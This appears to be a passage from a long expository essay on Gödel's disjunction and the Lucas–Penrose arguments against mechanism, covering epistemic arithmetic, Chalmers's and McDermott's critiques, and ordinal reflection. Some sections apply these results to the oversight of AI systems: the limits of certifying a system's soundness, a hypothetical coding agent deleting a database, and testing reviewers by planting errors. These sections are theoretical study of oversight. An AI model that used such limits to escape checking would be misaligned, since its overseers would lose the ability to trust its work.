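He also said that a mind that was a machine could not fully understand its own workings and would mistake this inability for boundlessness. Each time it proved a system sound, it would find a truth that the system missed, but it could never prove F* sound. Lucas's success against every machine he can certify is therefore no evidence against mechanism, because such a mind would have the same success.

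### What Gödel believed and what he said he had proved

Gödel was convinced that no machine matches the mind and that human reason can in principle settle every mathematical question. Cheng (2020), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, links this optimism to the mathematician David Hilbert's belief that no mathematical problem need remain unsolved. But Gödel did not think he could prove either conviction, and he called only the disjunction a "mathematically established fact".

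According to the philosopher Wilfried Sieg, Gödel said as early as 1939 that machines can never replace mathematicians, and was still trying to argue for the mind's superiority in a note of 1972. Avron (2020), in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose's Theses*, quotes Gödel's complaint that Turing had overlooked that the mind is "not static, but constantly developing". But this does not separate people from machines, since a program that learns also changes. In conversations that Hao Wang recorded, Gödel said that resolving the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth, would make it possible to prove that the mind is not a machine.

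Gödel thought that the disjunction counted against materialism whichever half was true. He argued that if no machine matches the mind, the mind is more than the brain, because the brain appears to be a machine with a finite number of parts. If some truths are beyond all human proof, he argued, people did not create mathematics, because creators know everything about what they create. These arguments are weaker than the disjunction. The first assumes that a Turing machine could do whatever a brain does, which is a claim about physics and biology. The second seems to fail for simpler inventions, since someone can make up the rules of a board game without knowing which player can force a win.

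### Putting the mind's knowledge into axioms

Gödel called the disjunction a mathematical fact, but K is not an ordinary mathematical set like the set of prime numbers. In the 1980s the logicians William Reinhardt and Stewart Shapiro, among others, developed systems called epistemic arithmetic, which treat K by stating principles for it without defining it. Koellner uses a version called EA_T, which also includes truth. It contains the axioms of PA and standard axioms for truth, such as the axiom that "A or B" is true exactly when A is true or B is true. It then adds four principles for K, here with "the mind knows A" as short for "A is absolutely provable":

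1. The mind knows every logically valid statement, such as "every number is either even or not even".
2. If the mind knows A, and knows that A implies B, then it knows B.
3. Whatever the mind knows is true.
4. If the mind knows A, it knows that it knows A.

EA_T also includes the assumption that the mind knows all these axioms, including those of PA. In particular, the mind knows that it makes no mistakes.

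No actual person is like this, and Koellner does not suggest otherwise. He gives the mind these powers to help the opponents of mechanism, who want to prove that K is larger than anything a machine can produce. If they cannot prove it even for such a mind, their failure counts more heavily against their argument.

Reinhardt proved that Gödel's disjunction follows from the axioms of EA_T. He also distinguished three versions of mechanism, which he called weak, strong and super-strong:

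- **Weak:** there is a machine that proves exactly what the mind can prove.
- **Strong:** the mind knows that there is a machine that proves exactly what the mind can prove.
- **Super-strong:** there is a machine of which the mind knows that it proves exactly what the mind can prove.

The weak thesis is mechanism, the claim that some machine matches the mind. Proving the first half of Gödel's disjunction, that no machine does, requires refuting this thesis.

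Reinhardt showed that EA_T refutes the super-strong thesis. Suppose there were such a machine, and let F be the set of statements it proves. The mind knows that everything it can prove is true. If it also knew that F and K were the same set, it could infer that F is consistent, so Con(F) would be in K and therefore in F. But everything in K is true, so F is consistent, and no consistent system of this strength proves its own consistency. The supposition therefore leads to a contradiction.

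Reinhardt proved that adding the weak thesis to EA_T produces no contradiction, so nobody can refute it from these axioms. He conjectured that the same was true of the strong thesis, and the logician Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000. EA_T therefore allows the idealised mind to be a machine and even to know that it is one, but not to know which one. This makes precise the possibility that Benacerraf raised against Lucas. An argument against mechanism therefore needs an assumption that goes beyond EA_T, although these results do not show that the mind is a machine.

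The strong and super-strong theses differ only in the order of "there is a machine" and "the mind knows", but the order changes the meaning. Before a raffle is drawn, everybody knows that some ticket will win, but nobody knows which. The refutation of the super-strong thesis shows that there is no machine which the mind knows to be its equal. People can easily leave out "which the mind knows" and conclude that no machine is the mind's equal, or move the phrase to the front and conclude that the mind cannot know it has an equal. The results of Reinhardt and Carlson show that neither conclusion follows. Koellner suspects that confusing these claims has led people to think they had a proof against mechanism.

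A defender of Lucas could reply that EA_T leaves something out. Opponents of mechanism do not state all their assumptions, so Koellner says only that EA_T seems to cover them. One possible omission is a notion of truth that applies to statements about truth itself. Koellner (2018) uses such a notion to examine Penrose's later argument in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*.

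### Finding out which machine one is

Lucas said that if he is a machine, it must be possible in principle to find out which one. In EA_T this is false if finding out means proving. Cheng adds that even if the mind knew that some machine matched it, no program could correctly decide from any given machine's description whether that machine matches the mind.

But people also learn things by other means. Avron imagines that Lucas learns, perhaps from his creator or from very good experimental data, that a certain formal system proves exactly the arithmetic he could have known up to last year. Lucas can now infer that the system is consistent, which he could not have known last year. There is no contradiction, because the system matched his mind as it was then. Gödel also allowed in his lecture that people might become certain by empirical means that the mind works like a computer.

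Wang also records Gödel's remark that if some theorem-proving computer were equivalent to human mathematical intuition, then either we would not know its exact specification or we would not know that it worked correctly. The developers of an AI system have its exact specification. So if its mathematical output ever matched what the idealised mind could prove, they could not prove that everything in this output was true, though testing could still give them strong evidence that it was.

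### Whose mind, and how certain?

Everything so far assumes that K is a definite set, and Avron denies this. Avron points out that, for any set of arithmetical statements, either the set differs from T or no formal system proves exactly its members. This purely mathematical part of the disjunction follows from a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski and has nothing to do with minds. It becomes a claim about people only if "everything that humans can demonstrate" picks out a definite set, and no theorem shows that it does.

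We can therefore learn very little from the disjunction about what people can do. For example, a machine can print all the true statements of arithmetic that someone has written on a blackboard. The first half of the disjunction is false of the blackboard, so the second half must be true, meaning that some truths are not on it. One of Avron's other examples is the set of statements that can be proved in at least one sound formal system. This set includes every truth of arithmetic, because adding a truth to PA as an axiom gives a sound system that proves it. No machine can print exactly these statements, so the first half is true and the second is false. Human mathematics could resemble either example, and we cannot tell which from the disjunction.

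It is also unclear whose mind K describes. Horsten (2005), in *Remarks on the Content and Extension of the Notion of Provability*, notes that Gödel and Lucas meant an ideal individual, while Penrose meant the mathematical community. Mathematicians also disagree about which proofs to accept. Some reject proofs that treat an infinite collection as a finished whole. Others claim to see that certain enormous infinite sets exist, while Avron reports having no such insight. Avron argues, against Penrose, that these disputes affect arithmetic. A mathematician who knows that a strong axiom about infinite sets is true also knows that set theory with this axiom is consistent. That consistency is a statement of arithmetic, and a mathematician who doubts the axiom cannot establish it. Lucas's reasoning would then imply that the first mathematician's mind surpasses the second's.

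Giving one person unlimited time does not remove the difficulty. Gödel told Wang that by "mind" he meant an individual mind with an unlimited lifespan, not the collective mind of the species. Avron answers that even an immortal Archimedes, working without other mathematicians, might never have discovered Gödel's theorems. And if the mind is Gödel's, it is not obvious whether this means his mind at four, twenty-five or seventy.

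People can also know things they cannot prove. Children know that 3 × 5 equals 5 × 3 and that the same holds for other numbers, but most could not prove the general rule. Avron is confident that ZFC, the standard system of set theory, is consistent, mainly because the best mathematicians have worked with it for more than a century without finding a contradiction. This is good evidence but not a proof. Shapiro argues that ZFC cannot contain all our unassailable mathematical knowledge, since we know its Gödel sentence. Avron agrees that we know it, but not with the absolute certainty that membership of K is supposed to require. A stricter standard of certainty would make K smaller, and a looser one might let in falsehoods.

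The philosopher Panu Raatikainen, reviewing *Gödel's Disjunction* (2016), a collection edited by Leon Horsten and Philip Welch, reports that Shapiro doubts any notion of idealised human knowability, including the one behind K, is sharp and stable enough to support an argument against mechanism. In the same book, the philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that once we begin to idealise there is no principled place to stop, and that every mathematical truth is provable in principle. If Williamson is right, K and T are the same set and no machine matches the idealised mind. But that conclusion would depend on a generous definition of "provable in principle", and would tell us nothing about what anyone can work out.

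According to a review for the Mathematical Association of America, Koellner's main difficulty is that we have no good model of the mind to idealise. When physicists imagine a frictionless surface, they know from a theory of friction what they have removed, but we have no comparable theory of what would remain of a mathematician's mind without limits of time, memory and attention. Koellner concludes, in a passage Cheng quotes, that either the two halves of Gödel's disjunction have no definite meaning, or they are themselves among the best examples we are likely to find of absolutely undecidable statements.

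A supporter of Gödel can reply that we do not need to define a concept to reason about it. Nobody has defined truth in simpler terms, yet logicians agree on principles for it. This is a fair defence of EA_T as mathematics, because Reinhardt's theorem holds for anything that satisfies the axioms, however vague our reasons for being interested in it. The defence helps less when we apply the theorem to people. Koellner concedes that there is little agreement on the principles for K, because people disagree about how ideal the idealised mind should be. Reinhardt showed only that if there is a definite set of humanly provable statements and it obeys these axioms, the disjunction is true of it.

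The doubts about K weaken the argument against mechanism more than they weaken Koellner's criticism of it. Proving that human mathematics exceeds every machine requires K to be definite. Koellner assumes for the sake of argument that K is definite and shows that the proof still fails.

### What the idealised mind can do that a reviewer cannot

Suppose K is definite and the axioms describe it correctly. The mind they describe would be an extraordinary overseer. It knows every logically valid statement, and Koellner points out that most of these contain more symbols than there are fundamental particles in the observable universe. It also knows everything that follows from what it knows, however long the derivation, so a proof of millions of lines would be no harder for it to follow than a proof of three lines.

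It would also know the result of every finite calculation, because PA can prove each one. Given the full program of a coding agent and all its inputs, it would know without running anything whether the agent deletes the database in its next billion steps. An overseer with this ability would not need samples, audits or a second opinion on such a question. Actual reviewers need all of these because they run out of time or make mistakes, even though most of what they miss follows from information they have.

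The disjunction does not concern mistakes of this kind. Even if its first half is true and no machine matches the idealised mind, a machine might still do better than every living mathematician on every problem that any of them will ever attempt. Horsten observes that a person has only finitely many proofs at any moment, and for any finite collection there is a program that prints it. So if people surpass every machine in what they can prove, the difference lies in what they could prove given unlimited time, not in what they prove during their lives.

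If the second half is true instead, some truths are beyond all human proof, perhaps including the consistency of a system too complicated for anyone to write down. A reviewer with a day to approve a large change to a program will reach the limits of what one person can read long before meeting such a truth. An organisation cannot infer from either half how many errors the reviewer will catch, or whether a machine would catch more.

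Gödel's claim about systems that the mind knows to be sound is more relevant to oversight. An overseer who has proved a machine's system F sound knows at least one truth that the machine cannot prove, namely Con(F). But the overseer gains this advantage by certifying the machine, so it cannot help with the certification, which is the difficult part.

Reinhardt proved a less encouraging result for a machine that is at least as good at mathematics as its overseer. Suppose the idealised mind can prove, for each statement, that if the mind can prove it, then the system F can too. Then the mind can also prove that it will never prove Con(F). If it did prove Con(F), F would prove it too, and would be inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. But the mind proves only truths, so F would also have to be consistent, which is a contradiction. Even an overseer with unlimited time who never made a mistake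 would need evidence other than proof to believe that such a machine was consistent.

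## Penrose's second argument and knowing that one's own reasoning is sound

In *The Emperor's New Mind*, Penrose argued against mechanism in much the same way as Lucas. *Shadows of the Mind* restates the argument in terms of programs that run forever. The computer scientist Drew McDermott gives a short version in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong* (1995). Suppose that a mathematician's methods amount to a program, A, which tries to establish that other programs never stop. A takes the number of a program and an input, and it stops only if it has established that the program runs forever on that input. Another program, number k, takes any number n and runs A on program n with input n. Given its own number, program k does exactly what A does when run on program k with input k. If A stopped, it would have established that program k runs forever on input k, but program k would have stopped too. So if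 A is sound, program k runs forever on input k and A never establishes this. A mathematician who knows that A is sound therefore knows something that A never establishes.

As with Lucas, the difficulty is how the mathematician could know that A is sound. Penrose first answered, in *Shadows of the Mind*, that if a formal system F captured our reasoning, we would recognise each of its axioms as true and each of its rules as valid, since we would hardly rely on rules we found dubious. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, replies that F might be a simulation of a whole brain, which receives a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the brain process, and nobody could tell by inspecting them whether they were valid.

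Penrose (1996) answered that he had meant only to show how far-fetched such a system would be. It would have to settle questions that standard set theory cannot settle, and those questions made no difference to our remote ancestors' survival. He thinks it more likely that natural selection favoured a general ability to understand, which no program captures. But a program could also have a general ability, since training can give it abilities that nobody designed rule by rule. His reply is an argument about evolution and relies little on Gödel's theorem.

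### Supposing that one is the machine

Later in the same chapter, Penrose gave a different argument, which most of his critics missed. Of the nine commentators on the book to whom he replied in the journal *Psyche*, only Chalmers discussed it in detail. Nobody has to inspect F. An idealised mathematician supposes "I am F", which is short for "F proves exactly the statements that I can prove", and works out what follows. The steps below follow Chalmers's reconstruction, with a change that Penrose made in his reply:

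1. Suppose that I am F.
2. I know that I am sound. So, on this supposition, F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" added as an axiom. On the supposition, the new axiom is true, and adding a true axiom to a sound system gives a sound system. So F′ is sound.
4. Therefore the Gödel sentence of F′, written G(F′), is true, and F′ does not prove it.
5. I have now proved "If I am F, then G(F′) is true". If I am F, then F proves this statement too, because F proves whatever I can prove.
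6. F′ contains everything in F and also has the axiom "I am F". So F′ proves G(F′).
7. This contradicts step 4, so I am not F. Since F could have been any formal system, no formal system captures my reasoning.

Step 2 improves on Lucas's argument. Lucas had to know that the machine's system was consistent, which for a system such as PA + R meant settling the Riemann hypothesis. Penrose's mathematician does not need to settle it. In 2018 nobody could tell whether PA + R was consistent, but a mathematician could still have reasoned, "If PA + R proves exactly what I can prove, then it proves only truths, because I prove only truths." This reasoning relies on what mathematicians know about themselves, so it does not matter how complicated F is. They also do not have to find out which machine they are, because each possible answer leads to a contradiction.

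Chalmers's version starts from the stronger supposition "I know that I am F". It therefore shows only that nobody could know which system they are, though Chalmers points out that even this result would rule out discovering the system by studying the brain, a possibility Gödel had left open. Penrose replied that "I am F" is enough, as steps 5 and 6 show, so he concluded that we are not F, whether or not we could have found out. He also inferred that consciousness arises from quantum processes and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that explaining it might take a revolution in physics.

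Chalmers found the argument free of the obvious flaws in earlier ones, but thought it seemed to reach its conclusion "as if by magic". One reason for suspicion is that a machine could go through the same steps as Penrose's mathematician. Suppose engineers build a theorem-proving program and give it the premise "I know that I am sound". The program could then falsely conclude that it is not any machine, so at least one of the premises must be wrong for that program.

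### Can a reasoner know that it is sound?

The premise "I know that I am sound" sounds modest. People who prove theorems for a living presumably trust their own methods, and Penrose says that the whole point of mathematical proof is to produce belief. But Chalmers argues that this premise leads to a contradiction by itself, even for a reasoner that is not a machine. Daryl McCullough, another of the commentators, suggested the central argument, which adapts a result of the logician Martin Löb. It makes four assumptions about a reasoner who can do ordinary arithmetic:

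- If the reasoner can establish a statement, it can also establish that it believes the statement.
- The reasoner knows that if it believes A, and believes that A implies B, then it believes B.
- The reasoner knows that whenever it believes something, it believes that it believes it.
- The reasoner knows that it does not believe a contradiction.

The last assumption concerns only consistency, so it is weaker than Penrose's premise. Gödel's method of constructing self-referring sentences gives a sentence G equivalent to "The reasoner does not believe G". The construction works whether or not the reasoner is a machine.

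The reasoner can argue that if it believed G, it would also believe that it did not believe G, because the two statements are equivalent. By the third assumption, it would also believe that it believed G. It would then believe a contradiction, and it knows that it does not. So it does not believe G. But this is equivalent to G, so the reasoner has established G, and by the first assumption it can establish that it believes G. It has therefore established both that it believes G and that it does not.

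Penrose derived a contradiction from two suppositions, that he was a formal system and that he knew he was sound, and he rejected the first. Chalmers derived a contradiction without the first supposition, so Penrose's contradiction gives us no reason to deny that we are machines. Chalmers instead rejects the supposition that we know we are sound. We may still be sound, and may have good evidence that we are, but he denies that we can know it "unassailably", with the certainty of a proof.

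This may seem to conflict with EA_T, the system of axioms in which Reinhardt proved Gödel's disjunction, because the idealised mind of EA_T knows that it makes no mistakes. EA_T avoids the contradiction through its grammar. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner explains that "the mind knows" is an operator in EA_T, attached directly to a statement like "not", rather than a property of the statement's code number. Gödel's construction works only for properties of numbers, so nobody can use it to write "The mind does not know this statement" in EA_T. Koellner adopted this restriction because earlier results by Gödel, John Myhill, Richard Montague and others had shown that principles like those of EA_T become inconsistent without it.

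Penrose's reply to Chalmers also relies on a restriction. He imagines a reasoner that pronounces only on whether particular programs run forever, and is always right. It may privately think that all its pronouncements are true. No contradiction follows, because Chalmers's sentence G is not about whether a program runs forever, so the reasoner never pronounces on it. Penrose compares this to set theory, where mathematicians can safely reason about sets of sets but not about the set of all sets. He adds that his book had followed such a restriction all along.

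The example shows that a reasoner can trust itself without contradiction, so Chalmers's result does not apply to every kind of self-trust. It is less clear whether the example saves Penrose's argument. In step 5 the mathematician proves "If I am F, then G(F′) is true" and infers that F proves it too. This statement is partly about the mathematician, so a reasoner that makes claims only about programs could not assert it, and a system that matches the mathematician only on questions about programs need not prove it. The philosopher Johannes Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, finds that restricting the principles to arithmetic makes the argument fail at this step and at step 3, which requires F′ to be sound.

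### Unassailable truths and Kempe's proof

Mathematicians make mistakes, so none of them is sound in the ordinary sense. Penrose answers that his argument concerns only what he calls unassailable truths. In *Shadows of the Mind* he imagines robot mathematicians that put a star beside any assertion they consider established beyond doubt by their own standards. The robots may make mistakes elsewhere, but they can correct them by the same standards. Penrose holds that human mathematicians are in a similar position, since with enough time and perseverance they can normally tell whether an argument is correct. He warns that calling mathematical reasoning fundamentally unsound would undermine every science that depends on it.

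McDermott asks what in actual mathematics corresponds to the star. Publication in a good journal is not enough. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Percy Heawood was the first to publish the flaw in the proof, in 1890. McDermott concludes that mathematicians spent those eleven years in a state of contradiction, and sees no reason to think any other period is different. Waiting a hundred years before awarding the star would not be safe either, because some errors have lasted longer.

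Kempe's case falls short of a contradiction, because the four-colour theorem is true. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, and Penrose points out that Kempe's attempt gave them an important ingredient. Mathematicians had accepted a bad argument for a true conclusion and eventually corrected it, which supports Penrose's view that errors are correctable. But the premise in step 2 is that the mathematician already knows that nothing with a star is false. Kempe's readers had no such knowledge about his proof before 1890, even though the error was later corrected.

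Penrose also considered how to remove errors that are rare and random. One could simulate every possible version of a robot in every possible setting and accept only what most of them assert. If their mistakes were independent, a majority would almost never be wrong. McDermott objects that the simulation would have to include the robots' colleagues, teachers and interests, and eventually whole universes, and that nobody would have grounds for believing the result sound. Kempe's proof suggests a simpler problem, which is that the mistakes may not be independent. Its readers were all misled by the same persuasive argument.

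McDermott complains that Penrose wants unassailability to be "both informal and guaranteed accurate". The word seems to have two meanings. It could describe statements that no correct reasoning could ever overturn, which are true, though mathematicians may be unable to tell which of their beliefs are among them. It could also describe statements that mathematicians feel sure of after careful checking, which they can identify but which may be false. Step 2 requires statements that mathematicians can both identify and guarantee. Penrose accepts this description and thinks it supports him. If mathematicians could guarantee a set of rules, he argues, they could also guarantee its Gödel sentence, so no set of rules could capture everything they can guarantee. That would follow if people had such a guarantee, but McDermott doubts that they do.

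McDermott has another objection to step 2. If someone handed him a printed program and showed that it embodied him, he would have no reason to believe that its conclusions were always correct, "quite the contrary". A computer follows its instructions consistently even when those instructions are to print "P and not-P". So discovering that a precise program underlies someone's thinking would not turn their opinions into the theorems of a sound system.

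Chalmers chose not to rely on human error in answering Penrose. If our mistakes were the only flaw in Penrose's argument, then part of our ability in arithmetic would be beyond any sound formal system, and we would in effect need to be unsound to recognise Gödel sentences. Chalmers finds that implausible. The argument would more likely fail even for an idealised mathematician who never made mistakes, and the work on its logical structure supports this.

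### Truth about truth

EA_T is compatible with mechanism, so Penrose's argument must use something that EA_T does not contain. Koellner identifies this as notions of truth and absolute provability that apply to statements about truth and provability. In EA_T, "true" applies only to statements that do not contain the word "true", and logicians agree on the axioms for this notion of truth. But Penrose's mathematician has to know "Everything I can prove is true". The mathematician can then prove this statement too, so it must also be true, and saying so applies "true" to a statement that already contains the word.

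Once this is allowed, so is the Liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", which is true if and only if it is not true. Chalmers's sentence G has the same structure, with "believe" in place of "true". In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, the philosopher Shapiro (2003) concluded that Penrose's premises contradict one another if "true" and "knowable" are unrestricted. Under the usual restrictions, Penrose's reasoning is either invalid or depends on assumptions that a mechanist can reject.

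Stern goes through the argument line by line and lists what it requires. In a version without the word "true", two principles are enough to justify every step:

- If the mind can prove A, then A.
- If A is a theorem of the theory in which we are reasoning, then the mind can prove A.

Each principle is plausible, but Myhill and Montague had shown that the two are inconsistent in any theory with a little arithmetic, if they hold for every sentence in its language. The contradiction comes from the sentence "The mind cannot prove this sentence". If the mind could prove it, it would be true, and so the mind could not prove it. Therefore the mind cannot prove it. But that is the sentence itself, so we have proved it, and by the second principle the mind can prove it after all.

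A version that uses the word "true" also needs principles that are inconsistent together, namely that if A then "A" is true, that simple inferences from truths lead to truths, and that truth behaves normally in arithmetic. Stern also tries limiting "true" to sentences that do not contain the word, but the contradiction returns because "The mind cannot prove this sentence" does not contain it. He concludes that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formalisation of Penrose's argument. The premises do imply that the mind is not a machine, but because they are inconsistent, in ordinary logic they also imply that it is one.

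### Repairing the argument

Gödel had hoped that solving these paradoxes would make it possible to prove that the mind is not a machine. Koellner tested the idea in a system called DTK, which extends a theory of truth by the logician Solomon Feferman. DTK distinguishes determinate statements, which are either true or false, from indeterminate ones such as the Liar sentence. Every statement of arithmetic is determinate. In DTK we may infer "A is true" from a statement A, or "the mind can prove A" from a proof of A, only if A is determinate.

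Gödel's disjunction is provable in DTK, but Penrose's argument is invalid there because it applies both of these rules to indeterminate statements. Koellner also shows that nobody can prove or refute either half of the disjunction in DTK. This result still holds when he strengthens the principles for provability, and he gives reasons to expect that no plausible change to the theory of truth would alter it.

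One theory of truth does give a proof against mechanism. In this theory, a statement of the form "A or B" is true only if A is true or B is true. Neither the Liar sentence nor its negation is true, so "The Liar sentence holds or it does not" is not true either. Stern supposes that some machine proves exactly what the mind can prove, and that every machine under consideration accepts all the laws of classical logic. The machine then proves "The Liar sentence holds or it does not", so the mind can prove it too. Since the mind proves only truths, the statement must be true, which the theory rules out. Therefore, none of the machines under consideration proves exactly what the mind can prove.

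The proof is valid, but Stern does not find it convincing as a case against mechanism, because it exploits an odd feature of the theory, which proves statements that it also proves not to be true. It would also be a strange victory for Penrose, because the machine would differ from the mind by proving a logical law that the mind does not accept in this case, not by missing a truth that the mind sees.

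In *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* (2022), the philosophers Antonella Corradini and Sergio Galvan are more favourable to Penrose. They take the statement that F matches the mind to be only about arithmetic. This makes it determinate, so the steps that Koellner rejected become legitimate. They do not reach Penrose's conclusion, because a formal system may still prove every truth of arithmetic that people can know. But they show that any such system must miss some truth outside arithmetic that people know. The obvious candidate is a statement like the one in step 5, which links F to what people can prove.

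If they are right, no formal system matches the mind in everything. But Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, stress that this would not make the mind superior, since a machine might still prove statements of arithmetic that no human could ever know. They add that people could never know such a machine to be consistent. Their proof wrongly assumes that a consistent system proves only truths of arithmetic. For example, people can prove that PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, but they cannot know the axiom, because it is false. The claim is correct if "sound" replaces "consistent", because people who knew that a machine was sound could know any theorem it proved from the fact that it had proved it.

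### Vouching for the overseer

Corradini and Galvan's corrected result implies that if an AI system could prove theorems of arithmetic that people could not establish even with its help, people could not also have proved the system sound. Oversight matters most for such systems. Penrose's second argument moves from a person's knowledge of their own soundness to the soundness of a machine, without any inspection of the program. A reviewer might try to get around the limit in this way by saying, "This system accepts exactly the proofs that I would accept. I am sound, so the system is sound." The inference is valid, but its conclusion is only as well supported as the reviewer's belief in their own soundness. If the reviewer and the system would both have accepted Kempe's proof, their agreement would not have revealed the error in it.

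A company would not certify an AI system because the system printed "I am sound", since an unsound system can print the same words. A human reviewer's assurance that their own reasoning is sound is no better evidence. Penrose needs this assurance as a premise about an idealised mathematician, but granting the premise for the sake of argument does not test whether it holds for anyone. To find out how reliable actual reviewers are, an organisation would have to check them against something other than their own confidence. It could, for instance, put known errors into proofs or code and count how many the reviewers find. The measured error rate would be evidence of their reliability, though it would fall far short of the certainty that Penrose's argument requires.

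## Whether machines can also step outside a formal system

The intuition behind Lucas's contest is partly right, and someone can accept every objection so far and still share it. The intuition is that a machine is stuck inside its axioms, while a person can step outside them and see that the whole system is consistent. No consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, but a short program can move from one system to a stronger one.

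### Adding consistency statements by program

PA does not prove Con(PA), but anyone who accepts that PA is sound should also accept Con(PA), and can add it as an axiom. The new system proves Con(PA) in one line but does not prove its own consistency, so the step can be repeated:

PA₁ = PA + Con(PA)

PA₂ = PA₁ + Con(PA₁)

PA₃ = PA₂ + Con(PA₂)

Logicians call this kind of step reflection. Given a program that lists a system's axioms, another program can write out the arithmetical statement that the system is consistent and add it to the list. A loop can repeat this step and pool the axioms of PA, PA₁, PA₂ and so on into one system, PA_ω.

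PA_ω proves separately that PA₁ is consistent, that PA₂ is consistent, and so on, but it does not prove the single statement that all these systems are consistent. Any proof in PA_ω uses only finitely many axioms, so it is already a proof in one of the pooled systems. The single statement therefore amounts to Con(PA_ω), which PA_ω cannot prove. A person easily moves from "each system is consistent" to "all the systems are consistent". The program can make the same move by applying its rule to the pooled list, which gives PA_ω + Con(PA_ω).

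Lucas calls such a rule a "Gödelizing operator" and replies that the mind can always go one stage further than a machine that has it. He is right that every such machine leaves something out, because however many stages a program covers, its theorems form a formal system with its own Gödel sentence. But Lucas also calls the step to the next stage easy and unproblematic. It is easy because it follows a rule that a program can follow too. The mathematician I. J. Good objected that if Lucas could prove he can always improve on a machine, engineers could use the proof to design a machine that always makes the improvement.

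Stepping outside a system by adding the statement that it is consistent can also lead to a contradiction. PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" is a consistent system, but adding the statement that this system is consistent produces a contradiction, because a system that contains PA cannot be consistent unless PA is. *Axiomatization and Incompleteness in Arithmetic and Set Theory* (Wrigley 2019) uses this example to show that the person who takes the step needs to know that the system is sound, not just consistent. A person or program that starts from PA avoids the problem because PA is sound and each step preserves soundness.

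### Names for infinite stages

Mathematicians number the later stages with ordinals, which continue past the whole numbers. The first ordinal after the whole numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and ω + ω comes after all of those. At stages with no immediate predecessor, such as ω and ω + ω, we combine all the earlier systems. At the other stages, we add to the previous system the statement that it is consistent. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing asked whether such a series, continued far enough, would solve every problem.

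The stages are difficult to write down. The language of arithmetic has no symbol for ω, so a statement that PA_ω is consistent has to refer to some program that lists its infinitely many axioms. Logicians therefore use whole numbers as names for ordinals. In a notation due to Stephen Kleene, 0 names 0, and if n names an ordinal, 2ⁿ names the next one. So 1 names 1, 2 names 2, 4 names 3, 16 names 4, and 65,536 names 5. To name ω, we need a program that lists names for larger and larger whole numbers, such as 0, 1, 2, 4, 16 and so on. If this is program number e, then 3 × 5ᵉ is a name for ω. Infinitely many programs produce such lists, so ω has infinitely many names.

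Simple arithmetic is enough to calculate the next name, but not to recognise whether a number is a name. The number 3 × 5ᵉ is a name only if program e produces an output for every input and each output names a larger ordinal than the one before. No algorithm can decide this for every program, much as no algorithm can solve the halting problem. No algorithm can list all the names either.

Turing found that with the right name, stage ω + 1 is enough to prove any true statement of the form "no number has this property". His method builds the statement into the name. For example, if R is the Riemann hypothesis written as a statement of arithmetic, the method uses a program that lists axioms in rounds. In round n, the program spends n steps searching for an exception to R. If it has not found one, it adds the axioms of PAₙ. Otherwise, it adds a system that has its own consistency as an axiom,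 which is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem.

If R is true, the program lists exactly the axioms of PA_ω. The next stage adds the statement that the listed system is consistent. PA proves that if R were false, the listed system would be inconsistent, so this version of stage ω + 1 proves R in a few lines.

Nobody could have won the million-dollar prize in this way, because the same few lines would exist even if R were false. To rely on them, we would first have to know that the program never finds an exception, which is what R states. Turing saw the problem and called the completeness theorem "of no value". His example was Fermat's last theorem, then unproved. If the theorem was true, the method would prove it, but only for someone who had in effect assumed it by accepting a certain formula as the name of an ordinal.

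### Reaching every truth of arithmetic

Adding consistency statements is a weak form of reflection. A stronger form adds, for every statement A, the axiom "If the system proves A, then A". When A is "0 = 1", this axiom implies that the system is consistent. Turing conjectured that repeating this form of reflection would reach every truth of arithmetic. Solomon Feferman refuted the conjecture in 1962 but proved it for a stronger form, called uniform reflection (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024, *Feferman's completeness theorem*). For each property that arithmetic can express, uniform reflection adds the axiom "For every number n, if the system proves that n has this property, then n has it". Feferman showed that every true statement of arithmetic has a named stage at which the system proves it.

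Surprisingly few stages are enough. Pakhomov and colleagues show that a true statement such as "This program stops on every input" can be proved in ω² + 1 stages under some name for that ordinal, where ω² is the ordinal reached after ω repetitions of ω. More complicated statements may need higher powers of ω. The number of stages therefore does not measure how hard a statement is to prove, because the difficulty can be moved into the name. In one proof, they take any arithmetical statement and construct a computable ordering of numbers that represents an ordinal exactly when the statement is true. Repeating reflection along this ordering justifies a form of induction along it, which proves the statement.

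Wrigley cites a theorem by Feferman and Clifford Spector showing that we can't generally avoid such tricks by choosing one name for each ordinal and following that path from the beginning. Some paths name every ordinal that has a name and still miss truths of the form "no number has this property". Other paths reach every truth of arithmetic, but *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) points out that identifying one of them is harder than identifying the truths of arithmetic.

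Feferman (1998), in *Ordinal logics*, describes a later restriction called autonomy, which requires people to recognise each name before using it. In the usual version, an earlier system in the series must first prove that the name is valid. This makes the steps safe, but a machine can follow the same rule. All the theorems the rule allows therefore belong to a single formal system, which has its own Gödel sentence.

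### Whether people can recognise the names

A human advantage would therefore have to lie in recognising ordinal names that no program can pick out. In *Gödel's Disjunctive Argument* (2022), Wrigley argues that Gödel's own position presupposes this ability. Gödel believed that people can in principle settle every question of arithmetic. One of his reasons was that if we know a system is sound, the statement of its consistency is as evident as its axioms. In a 2019 thesis, Wrigley accepts this for the finite stages, where we could in principle write the system out and inspect it. At later stages, we have no reason to think the system is sound unless we also know that the number in the consistency statement names an ordinal.

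Wrigley calls this the recursive-ordinal recognition ability and argues that the idealised mind has it if and only if no arithmetical statement is absolutely undecidable. The logician Torkel Franzén proved that a mechanical rule can turn any arithmetical statement into a number that is a name exactly when the statement is true. Anyone who could recognise all the names could therefore recognise every truth of arithmetic, by calculating the number and checking whether it was a name. So the ability gives us no independent reason to believe that people can settle every question of arithmetic, because having it is equivalent to being able to settle them all.

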